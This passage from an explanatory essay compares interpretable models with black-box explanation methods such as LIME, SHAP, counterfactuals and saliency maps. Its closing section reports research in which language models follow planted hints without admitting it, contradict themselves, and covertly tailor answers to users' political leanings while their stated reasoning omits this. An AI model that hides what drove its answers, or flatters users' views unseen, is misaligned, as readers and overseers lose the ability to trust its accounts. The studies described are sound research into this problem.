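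Foundation models have widened the average accuracy gap on benchmarks, but an interpretable model can still match them on a large medical task. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that GAMs are likely to do worst where the outcome depends on many variables at once. Suppose a loan is risky only when the applicant has an irregular income, a high rent and no savings. An EBM with terms for pairs of variables can only approximate that pattern.

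### What a gap means for a lender

In at least one credit-scoring comparison, the interpretable model was clearly less accurate. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Logistic regression, the interpretable model, had an AUC of 0.734, compared with 0.792 for a neural network.

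To see how this difference affects lending decisions, suppose that 10,000 similar people apply, of whom 1,520 would default and 8,480 would repay, and that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. The AUC then depends only on the distance between the centres of the two curves, which is 0.88 standard deviations for the logistic regression and 1.15 for the neural network. If the lender is willing to turn away 10% of the people who would repay, it loses 848 good customers with either model. It would also turn away about 525 of the future defaulters using the logistic regression and about 680 using the neural network, so choosing the readable logistic regression would mean about 155 more bad loans. Real scores rarely follow bell curves of equal width, and two models with the same AUC can identify different numbers of defaulters at the same cut-off.

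Even so, 155 bad loans may overstate the difference, because logistic regression is only one interpretable model. A GAM, for example, can fit curves where logistic regression fits straight lines. An interpretable model that closed half of the AUC gap would reduce the difference to about 80 bad loans.

Some hospital data suggest that a GAM can close nearly all of the accuracy gap between logistic regression and boosted trees. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.752, boosted trees had 0.784 and a GAM with terms for pairs of variables had 0.783. But the data included almost 4,000 variables, and the GAM had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, though doctors could look at the terms that mattered most for one patient.

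### The pneumonia model that got asthma wrong

Caruana and colleagues also described a case in which a readable model revealed a danger that an accuracy test would have missed. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02.

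The project also tried a less accurate system that learned rules people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

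An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed this. Suppose that 5 of every 100 asthmatic patients die in intensive care, and that 20 would die at home. A model trained on hospital records learns a risk of about 5%, which would put asthmatics among the safest patients, since about 11% of all patients in the real data died. The test patients come from the same records and received the same care, so about 5% of the asthmatics among them die too, and the estimate counts as correct. A model that gave their true risk without treatment would have scored worse. Exposing the fault would have required data on asthmatic patients whom doctors treated less intensively, and it would be unethical to withhold care to collect such data.

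The team concluded that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern. They could have tested for it by changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and seeing whether the score changed, and they could have repaired the networks by, for example, removing the asthma variable. But they worried about other patterns they didn't know to check for. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. They decided to use logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

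Caruana and colleagues later trained newer models on one of the data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They trained on 9,847 of the patients and tested on the other 4,352. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, a random forest 0.846, boosted trees 0.849 and the GAM with pairs 0.858. The readable GAM was the most accurate model they compared, although they did not retrain a neural network.

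The GAM's curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but the rule-based system had no rule that would have alerted the team to it. Another curve showed no patients with a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

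An expert can delete a curve from such a model or redraw it. That doesn't fully solve the problem, since other variables, such as wheezing, may still make the risk look somewhat lower than it is. The data also can't show how high the redrawn risk should be. And experts have to notice the mistake first. Asthma stood out because the model contradicted what every doctor knows, but they could easily have missed a wrong curve that looked medically sensible. The GAM had 56 terms, far too many to hold in mind at once, so its readers had to work through them one by one.

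### Images, text and language models

Every column in a table already means something to a person, but a single pixel means almost nothing, and a word's meaning can change with the words around it. This gives neural networks the advantage that Crook and colleagues describe. INSEAD Knowledge lists image-based diagnosis, face detection and tools such as ChatGPT among applications where a black box may be the only feasible option. A readable model can still handle some narrow text tasks, such as sorting complaints by giving points to certain words, but no readable model can answer open-ended questions or write a usable summary of a patient's history.

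*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) is more optimistic about images, claiming that many techniques make image networks much more interpretable without reducing their accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. Most of these techniques keep a neural network and add a readable stage. Rudin's prototype networks, which compare parts of pictures, are one example.

A concept bottleneck makes a network convert an image into estimates for named concepts before it produces an answer. For a chest X-ray, the first stage might estimate the probability that the film shows a dense spot, an irregular edge or fluid around the lung. The second stage, which can be as simple as a scorecard, uses only those estimates. A radiologist who thinks the edge is smooth can correct that estimate and see how the result changes. To build such a model, somebody usually has to label thousands of films with the concepts,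 and the model may lose accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters.

The names of the concepts can also mislead. If the metal marker from the intensive-care ward often appeared with irregular edges in training, the first stage might raise its estimate for "irregular edge" when it detects the marker. If developers train both stages together, the first stage can also pass on information unrelated to the concept, for example by giving an estimate of 0.74 instead of 0.71. The second stage would use the difference, but the radiologist would see only a fairly irregular edge. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the commas and full stops involves the same kind of hidden signal.

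### Do the parts mean what their labels say?

Researchers have also built networks with readable parts for tabular data, where the labels on those parts are easier to check. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts with an ordinary neural network and adds a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the first one's internal activity into features, most of which are inactive in any one case. The final answer is a weighted sum of the active features. To label each feature, a separate program searches for a short rule that describes the training cases that activate it most strongly.

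XNNTab performed well when Elhadri and colleagues tested it on seven data sets. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. XNNTab came within two points of XGBoost on six of the seven and was slightly ahead on one of those six. On the seventh, which is about types of forest cover, it scored 0.878 against XGBoost's 0.942. It matched or beat logistic regression and single decision trees on all seven, but the researchers did not compare it with an EBM, which is harder to beat.

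Its labels are less convincing. In a data set about people's incomes, one feature is labelled with the rule "female, aged 18 or under, working 24 hours a week or less", but only 236 of the 978 people who strongly activate the feature fit it. Across the features Elhadri and colleagues list for this data set, the rules fit between 24% and 82% of the people who strongly activate each feature. Some features have no rule but still affect the answer. A reader can therefore see the exact weighted sum but only partly know what the features in it represent. Even with perfect labels, the reader would have to weigh about 29 active features for an average person in the income data, and 115 for an average patch of forest. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they add the rules afterwards and that the rules are not always complete.

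*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes another way to make the last step of a tabular foundation model readable. Its model, KernelICL, predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A loan officer could see that an application got a high risk score because it resembled certain borrowers who defaulted, but not why the network rated them as similar. Miftachov and colleagues report that KernelICL does as well as existing foundation models on 55 data sets. Eisenberg and colleagues tested stand-ins for KernelICL, which scored between 0.5 and 4.7 points lower than TabICLv2, depending on the collection of data sets.

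Eisenberg and colleagues' own model, TICL³, comes closer. It first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole data set. For each new case, it uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find the 400 most similar past cases and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. Adding the two models together gives each variable a single weight for that case. TICL³ was only 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it outperformed CatBoost on 266 of 386 data sets. A faster version had almost the same accuracy, but all of its weights were zero for 44% of the real cases the researchers checked, so it gave no explanation of those cases in terms of the variables.

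The weights in TICL³ determine the score, but they don't fully show how the model reached it. Eisenberg and colleagues tested the model on artificial data where they knew which variables had produced each outcome. When they let it pick the right number of variables for each case, its picks had an average F1 score of 0.54, which was better than the EBM's but far below the maximum of 1. They also warn that the weights don't show how a variable affected the choice of similar cases. A lender could truthfully show an applicant a weight of zero for her postcode, even though it had helped determine which past borrowers the model compared her with.

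## How are black-box decisions explained afterwards, and how do those explanations go wrong?

The best-known methods for explaining a black box's outputs afterwards are LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and, for images, saliency maps. They provide different kinds of information about a model, and readers who mistake one kind for another can form a false belief even when the method has worked correctly.

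A small loan example shows how. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and keeps it secret, which makes it a black box to everyone else:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − debt ratio

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes to debt payments. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 55. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 35 scores 50 + 20 − 35 = 35, so the lender turns her down, and she asks why.

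### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the case with random changes to the inputs.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted copies.
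5. Report that model's weights as the explanation.

For text, the copies leave out some of the words. For images, they hide patches of the picture.

For the refused applicant, LIME would estimate weights of about 0.5 points per thousand dollars of income and −1 point per percentage point of debt. These match the formula because it is linear everywhere. Suppose instead that the score also jumped by 10 points once income passed $45,000. If all the copies had incomes within $3,000 of the applicant's, none would reach the jump and the explanation would omit it. If the copies ranged more widely, the jump would inflate the weight on income. Someone has to choose how widely the copies range, and the applicant will rarely know what they chose.

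### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each contributes. To explain a model, the inputs become the players, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and a reference score. An analyst starts from the reference, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and notes how much the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

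φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the reference group. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 25 and a score of 50. Changing the income to 40 lowers the score to 45, and then changing the debt ratio to 35 lowers it further to 35. The Shapley values are −5 for income and −10 for debt. The order of the changes doesn't affect these values, because the formula simply adds the effects of income and debt.

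The order in which the inputs change would matter if the lender also took 6 points off anyone with an income below 45 and a debt ratio above 30. Starting from a single reference applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 25, changing income would lower the score by 5 points if it changed first and 11 if it changed second. Changing the debt ratio would lower it by 10 points if it changed first and 16 if it changed second. Averaging over the two orders gives −8 for income and −13 for debt, so half of the 6-point penalty is assigned to each input.

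Under the original formula, debt is the main reason the applicant scores lower than the average applicant. But she may care more about how she differs from the people who got loans. Suppose the average approved applicant has an income of 70 and a debt ratio of 22, and so scores 63. Compared with that applicant, her Shapley values are −15 for income and −13 for debt, so income is the main reason for her lower score.

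| Question | Income | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score respond to small changes? (LIME) | +0.5 per thousand dollars | −1 per percentage point |
| Why is her score below the average applicant's? (Shapley) | −5 | −10 |
| Why is her score below the average approved applicant's? (Shapley) | −15 | −13 |
| What single change would get her approved? (counterfactual) | Up by 40, to 80 | Down by 20, to 15 |

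Every row describes the formula correctly. A lender that has to state its main reason for a refusal could truthfully name either input, depending on which reference group it used. An applicant who didn't know the group could not tell what the reason meant.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. With 20 inputs, each input requires comparing 524,288 sets. The most popular software, SHAP, therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, though it has faster exact methods for some models, such as decision trees.

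### Counterfactual explanations

A program finds a counterfactual by searching for the case closest to the applicant's that would have received a different decision. She needs 20 more points, which she could get by raising her income by 40, by lowering her debt ratio by 20, or by raising her income by 20 and lowering her debt ratio by 10.

Which of these changes is closest depends on how they are measured. If $1,000 of income counts the same as one percentage point of debt, the debt change is smaller. But each change can also be compared with how much applicants typically differ. If incomes typically vary by $30,000 and debt ratios by 10 percentage points, the income change is 1.3 times the typical variation and the debt change is 2 times, so the income change is smaller. A program that shows only the closest change leaves out how it measured them.

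Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the new values, but it can still mislead about the world. The applicant pays $14,000 a year on her debts, which is 35% of her $40,000 income. If she got a raise and her payments stayed the same, her debt ratio would fall too. A raise of about $18,000, to about $58,000, would be enough, because it would lower the ratio to 24% and bring her score up to 55. The advice to earn $40,000 more assumes that the ratio stays at 35%, which would happen only if she also doubled her debt payments.

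### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through a neural network computes this for every pixel. But the gradient misses some important pixels. If a shadow on an X-ray has already pushed the tumour score close to its maximum, darkening the shadow slightly barely changes the score, so the gradient there is near zero.

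Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a completely black one, to the real image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the formula:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The pixels' scores sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which Shapley values share. In practice, software adds up between 20 and 300 steps along the path. As with Shapley values, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. The first factor is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a map of this kind could leave out the dark area that shows a collapsed lung.

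A saliency map also shows which parts of an image influenced the output, but not how the network used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produced much the same map of evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps made from plain gradients changed a great deal, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp images, barely changed. They looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A radiologist could find such a map convincing because it traces the outline of a lesion, even though the method would trace much the same outline for a network that had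 not learned to recognize lesions.

Researchers later found that passing the test is weak evidence that a method is good, though the test can still expose a bad one. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can score well, because the test rewards low similarity between maps and maps of pure noise don't resemble each other. They also found that the layers below the randomized ones still send strong signals from the same parts of the image, so some similarity between the maps is expected.

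### What happens when methods disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same case. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

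The team then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic. When the team compared each method's 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put fewer than one word in ten in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP, which both worked with patches of the picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

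Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. Two methods can therefore disagree about an applicant without either being wrong about the model. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the value of the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Gradients and SmoothGrad measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, like the first row of the loan table, while the other two measure contributions relative to a baseline, like the Shapley rows.

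Analysts don't choose between explanations by deciding which question they want answered. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the responses reflected either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no idea of how to decide. This freedom to choose can also be abused. Earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown that people can deliberately give a biased model innocent-looking explanations.

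### Correlated inputs and cases that don't exist

To work out what an input contributes, most methods have to "remove" it, and *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two ways to do this. An analyst can keep the applicant's other inputs fixed and let the removed ones vary as they do among real people who share the fixed values. Or the analyst can ignore how the inputs are related and fill in the removed values from people who may be nothing like the applicant.

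Both choices can produce misleading explanations. Suppose the lender's form also asks for a postcode, which the formula ignores, and that applicants from this woman's postcode score 44 on average instead of 50. If the analyst keeps the link between inputs, postcode gets −6 in every order in which it comes first, although changing it would never change anyone's score. Breaking the link correctly gives postcode zero, but the black box then has to score people who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Its outputs for them may be meaningless because it learned nothing about such people in training, yet the explanation includes those outputs in its averages.

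Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how well partial dependence plots reproduce a model's predictions when inputs are correlated. These plots show what a model's average prediction would be if everyone in the data had the same value for one input. For each artificial data set, they added up the curves for all the inputs and checked how much of the variation in the model's predictions the sum reproduced. With a correlation of 0.85 between every pair of inputs, the curves reproduced about 90% of the variation for two models built from decision trees, but only 54% for a neural network and 62% for another smooth model. Selbæk and Hammer suspect, but did not directly test, that the curves did better for the tree-based models because those models' outputs stay within the range they learned, while smooth models can produce extreme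 outputs far from the data.

Correlation also makes explanations unstable. If income and debt ratio carry much of the same information, a model can rely on either, and chance may decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can have all three of these properties:

- it matches what the model actually uses
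- it stays the same when someone retrains the model with different random settings
- it ranks every input above or below every other, with no ties.

Caraker and colleagues found that rankings of input importance were unstable on 68% of 77 public data sets. In their credit example, income could be the top factor in about half of 20 retrained models and debt ratio in the other half. Each ranking may be faithful to its own model, so the Rashomon effect applies to explanations too. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which makes the ranking stable and shows interchangeable inputs as tied. But a lender usually uses one model to refuse an applicant, and the average may not describe that model.

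An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead a reader about the world. Suppose a program measures the brightness of a spot on an X-ray and subtracts the machine's exposure setting, because longer exposures change the brightness of the whole film. Exposure has nothing to do with cancer, but the program needs it to measure the spot correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and reports that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all give them importance. A doctor who saw "exposure" high on the list might wrongly conclude that the program had a fault like the one with the metal marker.

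### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves the best-known limit on feature attributions, which is that some of the most popular methods can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others', its attributions are also the sum of theirs. The theorems also assume that the model could come from a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily satisfy.

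A case with one input shows why the problem arises. Suppose two lenders' scores both equal 45 at an income of $40,000 and 50 at the reference income of $50,000. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be −5 for both. The first lender's score rises steadily between the two incomes, while the second's falls to 43 at $42,000 before climbing to 50. If an applicant earning $40,000 earned $2,000 more, she would gain a point at the first lender and lose two at the second, but she can't tell from the −5 which would happen. With more inputs, completeness no longer fixes each input's attribution, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs of models still exist for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity.

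The theorems therefore show that the common inference from "income has a large negative attribution" to "a slightly higher income would help" isn't safe unless the reader knows something more about the model. It is safe for a linear model like the one in the loan example. The theorems also apply to using attributions to find out whether a model depends on a feature it should ignore, or what a person should change to get a different decision. They don't show that attributions usually fail at these tasks, only that success isn't guaranteed. The theorems don't cover plain gradients and LIME, because these need not be complete, and the gradient directly measures the effect of a small change.

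Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from this that once people have decided exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly with changed inputs can work better than a complicated attribution method. For example, to learn whether $2,000 more income would help, the lender can enter an income of 42 and look at the score.

### Large values for inputs that make no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva found a different fault in Shapley values, which remains even when someone computes them exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they showed that an input can have no bearing on a prediction and still get a larger value than one that does. A later paper has an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two yes/no inputs, A and B:

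| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, A alone determines the output, because the output is 1 whenever A is 1, whatever B is. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Fixing A at 1 first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing B at 1 first raises the average from 0.75 to 1.25, and then fixing A at 1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The Shapley value of A is the average of that gain and loss, which is zero, while B gets 0.25. This happens because the averages include the top half of the table, where A is 0 and B matters a great deal, even though those rows have nothing to do with this case.

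In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no inputs to see how common the problem is. They call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that would guarantee the output. For 62% of the functions, at least one case had an irrelevant input with a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A function counted towards that 62% even if only one of its 16 cases was affected. Their counts imply that the problem affected about 10% of all cases, and that an irrelevant input had the largest value in about 0.2%. Real models are not random functions of four yes/no inputs, so these percentages don't measure how often a loan applicant would get a misleading answer.

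In 2023, the same researchers called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, but in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) they blame the averaging instead. They replace v(S) with a function that equals 1 if fixing the inputs in S is enough to guarantee an output close to the one being explained, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, this gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 0. When they compared the new scores with those from the standard SHAP software on ten tabular data sets and a collection of handwritten digits, the two rankings had almost nothing in common.

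The standard Shapley scores show how each input moves the average output, while the new ones show which inputs guarantee the result, so that comparison doesn't prove the standard scores wrong. People who ask what settled their case will usually mean which inputs guaranteed the result. But proving that a set of inputs guarantees a result takes a lot of computation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) found that functions of this kind are at least as hard to compute as the standard ones, and the 2025 software checks only a sample of cases, so its guarantees hold only for that sample.

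### Does a simpler explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that any after-the-fact explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong about it somewhere, however well the method is designed, because an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same as the black box, and nobody would need the black box. A simple model that agrees with a black box on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision cannot tell which group her case is in.

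This is convincing when the explanation is a second model presented as a substitute for the first. But a simpler explanation can leave out details and still be true. For example, "With the same income and a debt ratio of 15, you would have scored 55" and "Your debt ratio put you 10 points below the average applicant" are both exactly true and much simpler than the lender's formula.

A partial explanation can be true and still mislead. An applicant who hears only about her debt ratio may conclude that her income was fine, even though her income lowered her score more than her debt did when both are compared with those of approved applicants. To avoid such mistakes, readers need to know which question the explanation answers and what it leaves out, but a ranked list of inputs seldom includes this information. LIME's weights are especially hard to judge because they hold only for cases near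 the one being explained, and the explanation usually doesn't specify how near.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that such explanations also cannot support a real challenge to a decision. He says that someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation built by a different system, not the reasoning that produced the decision. This criticism is fair to LIME's fitted model but too sweeping for counterfactuals. An applicant can have the lender test a counterfactual on the model itself, which could show, for instance, that correcting a wrongly recorded debt would reverse the refusal. To judge whether the weight on debt was reasonable, she would still need the formula.

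Leonelli also thinks that Rudin's remedy of using an interpretable model is no longer available in many fields, since nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes having a language model extract facts from documents and pass them to a network of explicit probabilities that experts have drawn up in advance. He acknowledges that translating reliably between the two is an unsolved problem.

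### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer offer the most direct evidence in defence of after-the-fact explanation. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. Using 13 real data sets and four kinds of black box, they turned each explanation method's output into one curve per input. For SHAP and LIME, this meant averaging the explanations of many cases with similar values. They then added up the curves, fitting only the overall level, and compared the sums with the black box's outputs on new cases.

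The SHAP curves reproduced 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, partial dependence plots 70% and LIME 54%. When the researchers shuffled the values within each curve, every method did worse than a constant guess, so the original curves did contain information about the models. LIME's score rose to 76% once they rescaled its curves, which suggests that it often gets the shape of an effect right but understates its size. For models that predict a number, LIME's software also stores two copies of the weights, one with the signs reversed. The obvious copy to use is the wrong one, so an analyst who didn't notice would report every effect backwards.

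Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictors against the real outcomes, on the data sets where the task was to predict one of two classes:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

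The additive model is a GAM, with one readable curve per input. Selbæk and Hammer say their results tend to count against Rudin's view. A user of the black box keeps its extra accuracy, and the SHAP curves show nearly as much about the task as the interpretable model would have.

The results also give critics grounds for doubt. The curves describe a model's average behaviour over many cases, so a method can get them right and still misdescribe the decision about a particular applicant. The researchers estimate that correlated inputs lower the score by only 1% to 2% at typical levels of correlation, but this estimate comes from artificial data. On the real data sets, rescaling the partial dependence curves raised their score from 70% to about 81%, so correlation may lower that method's score much more. The researchers also left out one real data set because one model's partial dependence plots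 on it were far worse than a constant guess. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

The researchers tested six measures of explanation quality by damaging explanations on purpose and checking whether each measure scored the intact version higher. Three of them, including the researchers' own, did so at least 95% of the time. Two others, which reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs, did so only about a third of the time. Relying on a quality score can therefore be misleading, since a short, tidy explanation can still be wrong.

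The additive model scores slightly higher than the best rebuilt predictor, and its curves are exact because they are the model itself. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining lead of 0.017 to interactions between inputs, which separate curves cannot show. If a black box refused a loan because the applicant had irregular income, high rent and no savings together, the curves would show her three modest effects but not the combination that led to the refusal.

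## Do a language model's stated reasons show how it reached its answer?

To use LIME or Shapley values, an analyst runs a black box many times and calculates how its output changes with its inputs. With a language model, anyone can ask for reasons. Suppose the hospital gives a language model the notes of the woman with the cough, and it recommends an urgent CT scan. When the radiologist asks why, it writes that her years of smoking and the shadow near her collarbone make cancer likely. The model generates this explanation as it generates all its text, by repeatedly picking a likely next word, even though the result reads like a colleague's account. Training makes the text fluent and helpful but doesn't normally compare the stated reasons with the computation behind the recommendation, so nothing guarantees that they match.

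*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model writing an explanation has no separate record of how it made its prediction. Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction, so the radiologist may get reasons for an answer the model would not otherwise have given.

A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, can influence that answer. Each new word depends on the text so far, so a model that has written "17 × 6 = 102" can use the 102 in its next step. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it. But text written before the answer may also only justify an answer the model had already reached. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) produced such text on purpose. It asked models to solve some problems step by step, and for others it supplied the answer and asked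 for convincing steps that led to it. Both instructions produce a series of steps ending in an answer.

### Planting a hint

The most common test changes one thing in the input and checks whether the stated reasons mention it. The version in *CRoS* (2026) works as follows:

1. Ask a model many questions and keep the ones it answers correctly.
2. Ask those again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
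3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Work out the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option. Suppose a model reads the coughing woman's notes and names cancer as the most likely diagnosis. When the prompt also includes the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is pneumonia", the model names pneumonia instead, and its chain of thought discusses her cough and the shadow but not the professor. The notes haven't changed, so the hint almost certainly changed the answer. The score counts only answers that switch to the hint. If 40 out of 200 switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those, the model scores 25%.

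Turpin and colleagues (2023) popularized this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Cues like this lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36% across 13 reasoning tasks, and the models' explanations systematically failed to mention the cues.

Those models wrote a chain of thought only when a prompt asked for one. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to write a long one before every answer, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) repeated the test on such models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to a hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times as long when it didn't mention the hint,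 so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Models can also contradict themselves when the prompt contains no hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, giving a coherent-looking argument each time. The researchers suspect that the models have a built-in leaning towards yes or no, which they then rationalise. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for some production models. It was only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on, although the same Claude model did poorly on another test.

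### Newer models and users' opinions

Newer models' stated reasons still leave out influences on their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models clues about the user's opinions rather than hints at a wrong answer. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the clues show whether the user is liberal or conservative. Some clues summarized the user's views, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in the results of a software tool, such as a search of the user's files.

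The team then looked for reasoning that stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the clue. They measured hidden tailoring as

share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the intention)

If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning leaves out the intention in 60% of those, the result is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. In the experiment, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference in each condition. All 15 models stated the intention less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated the intention less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

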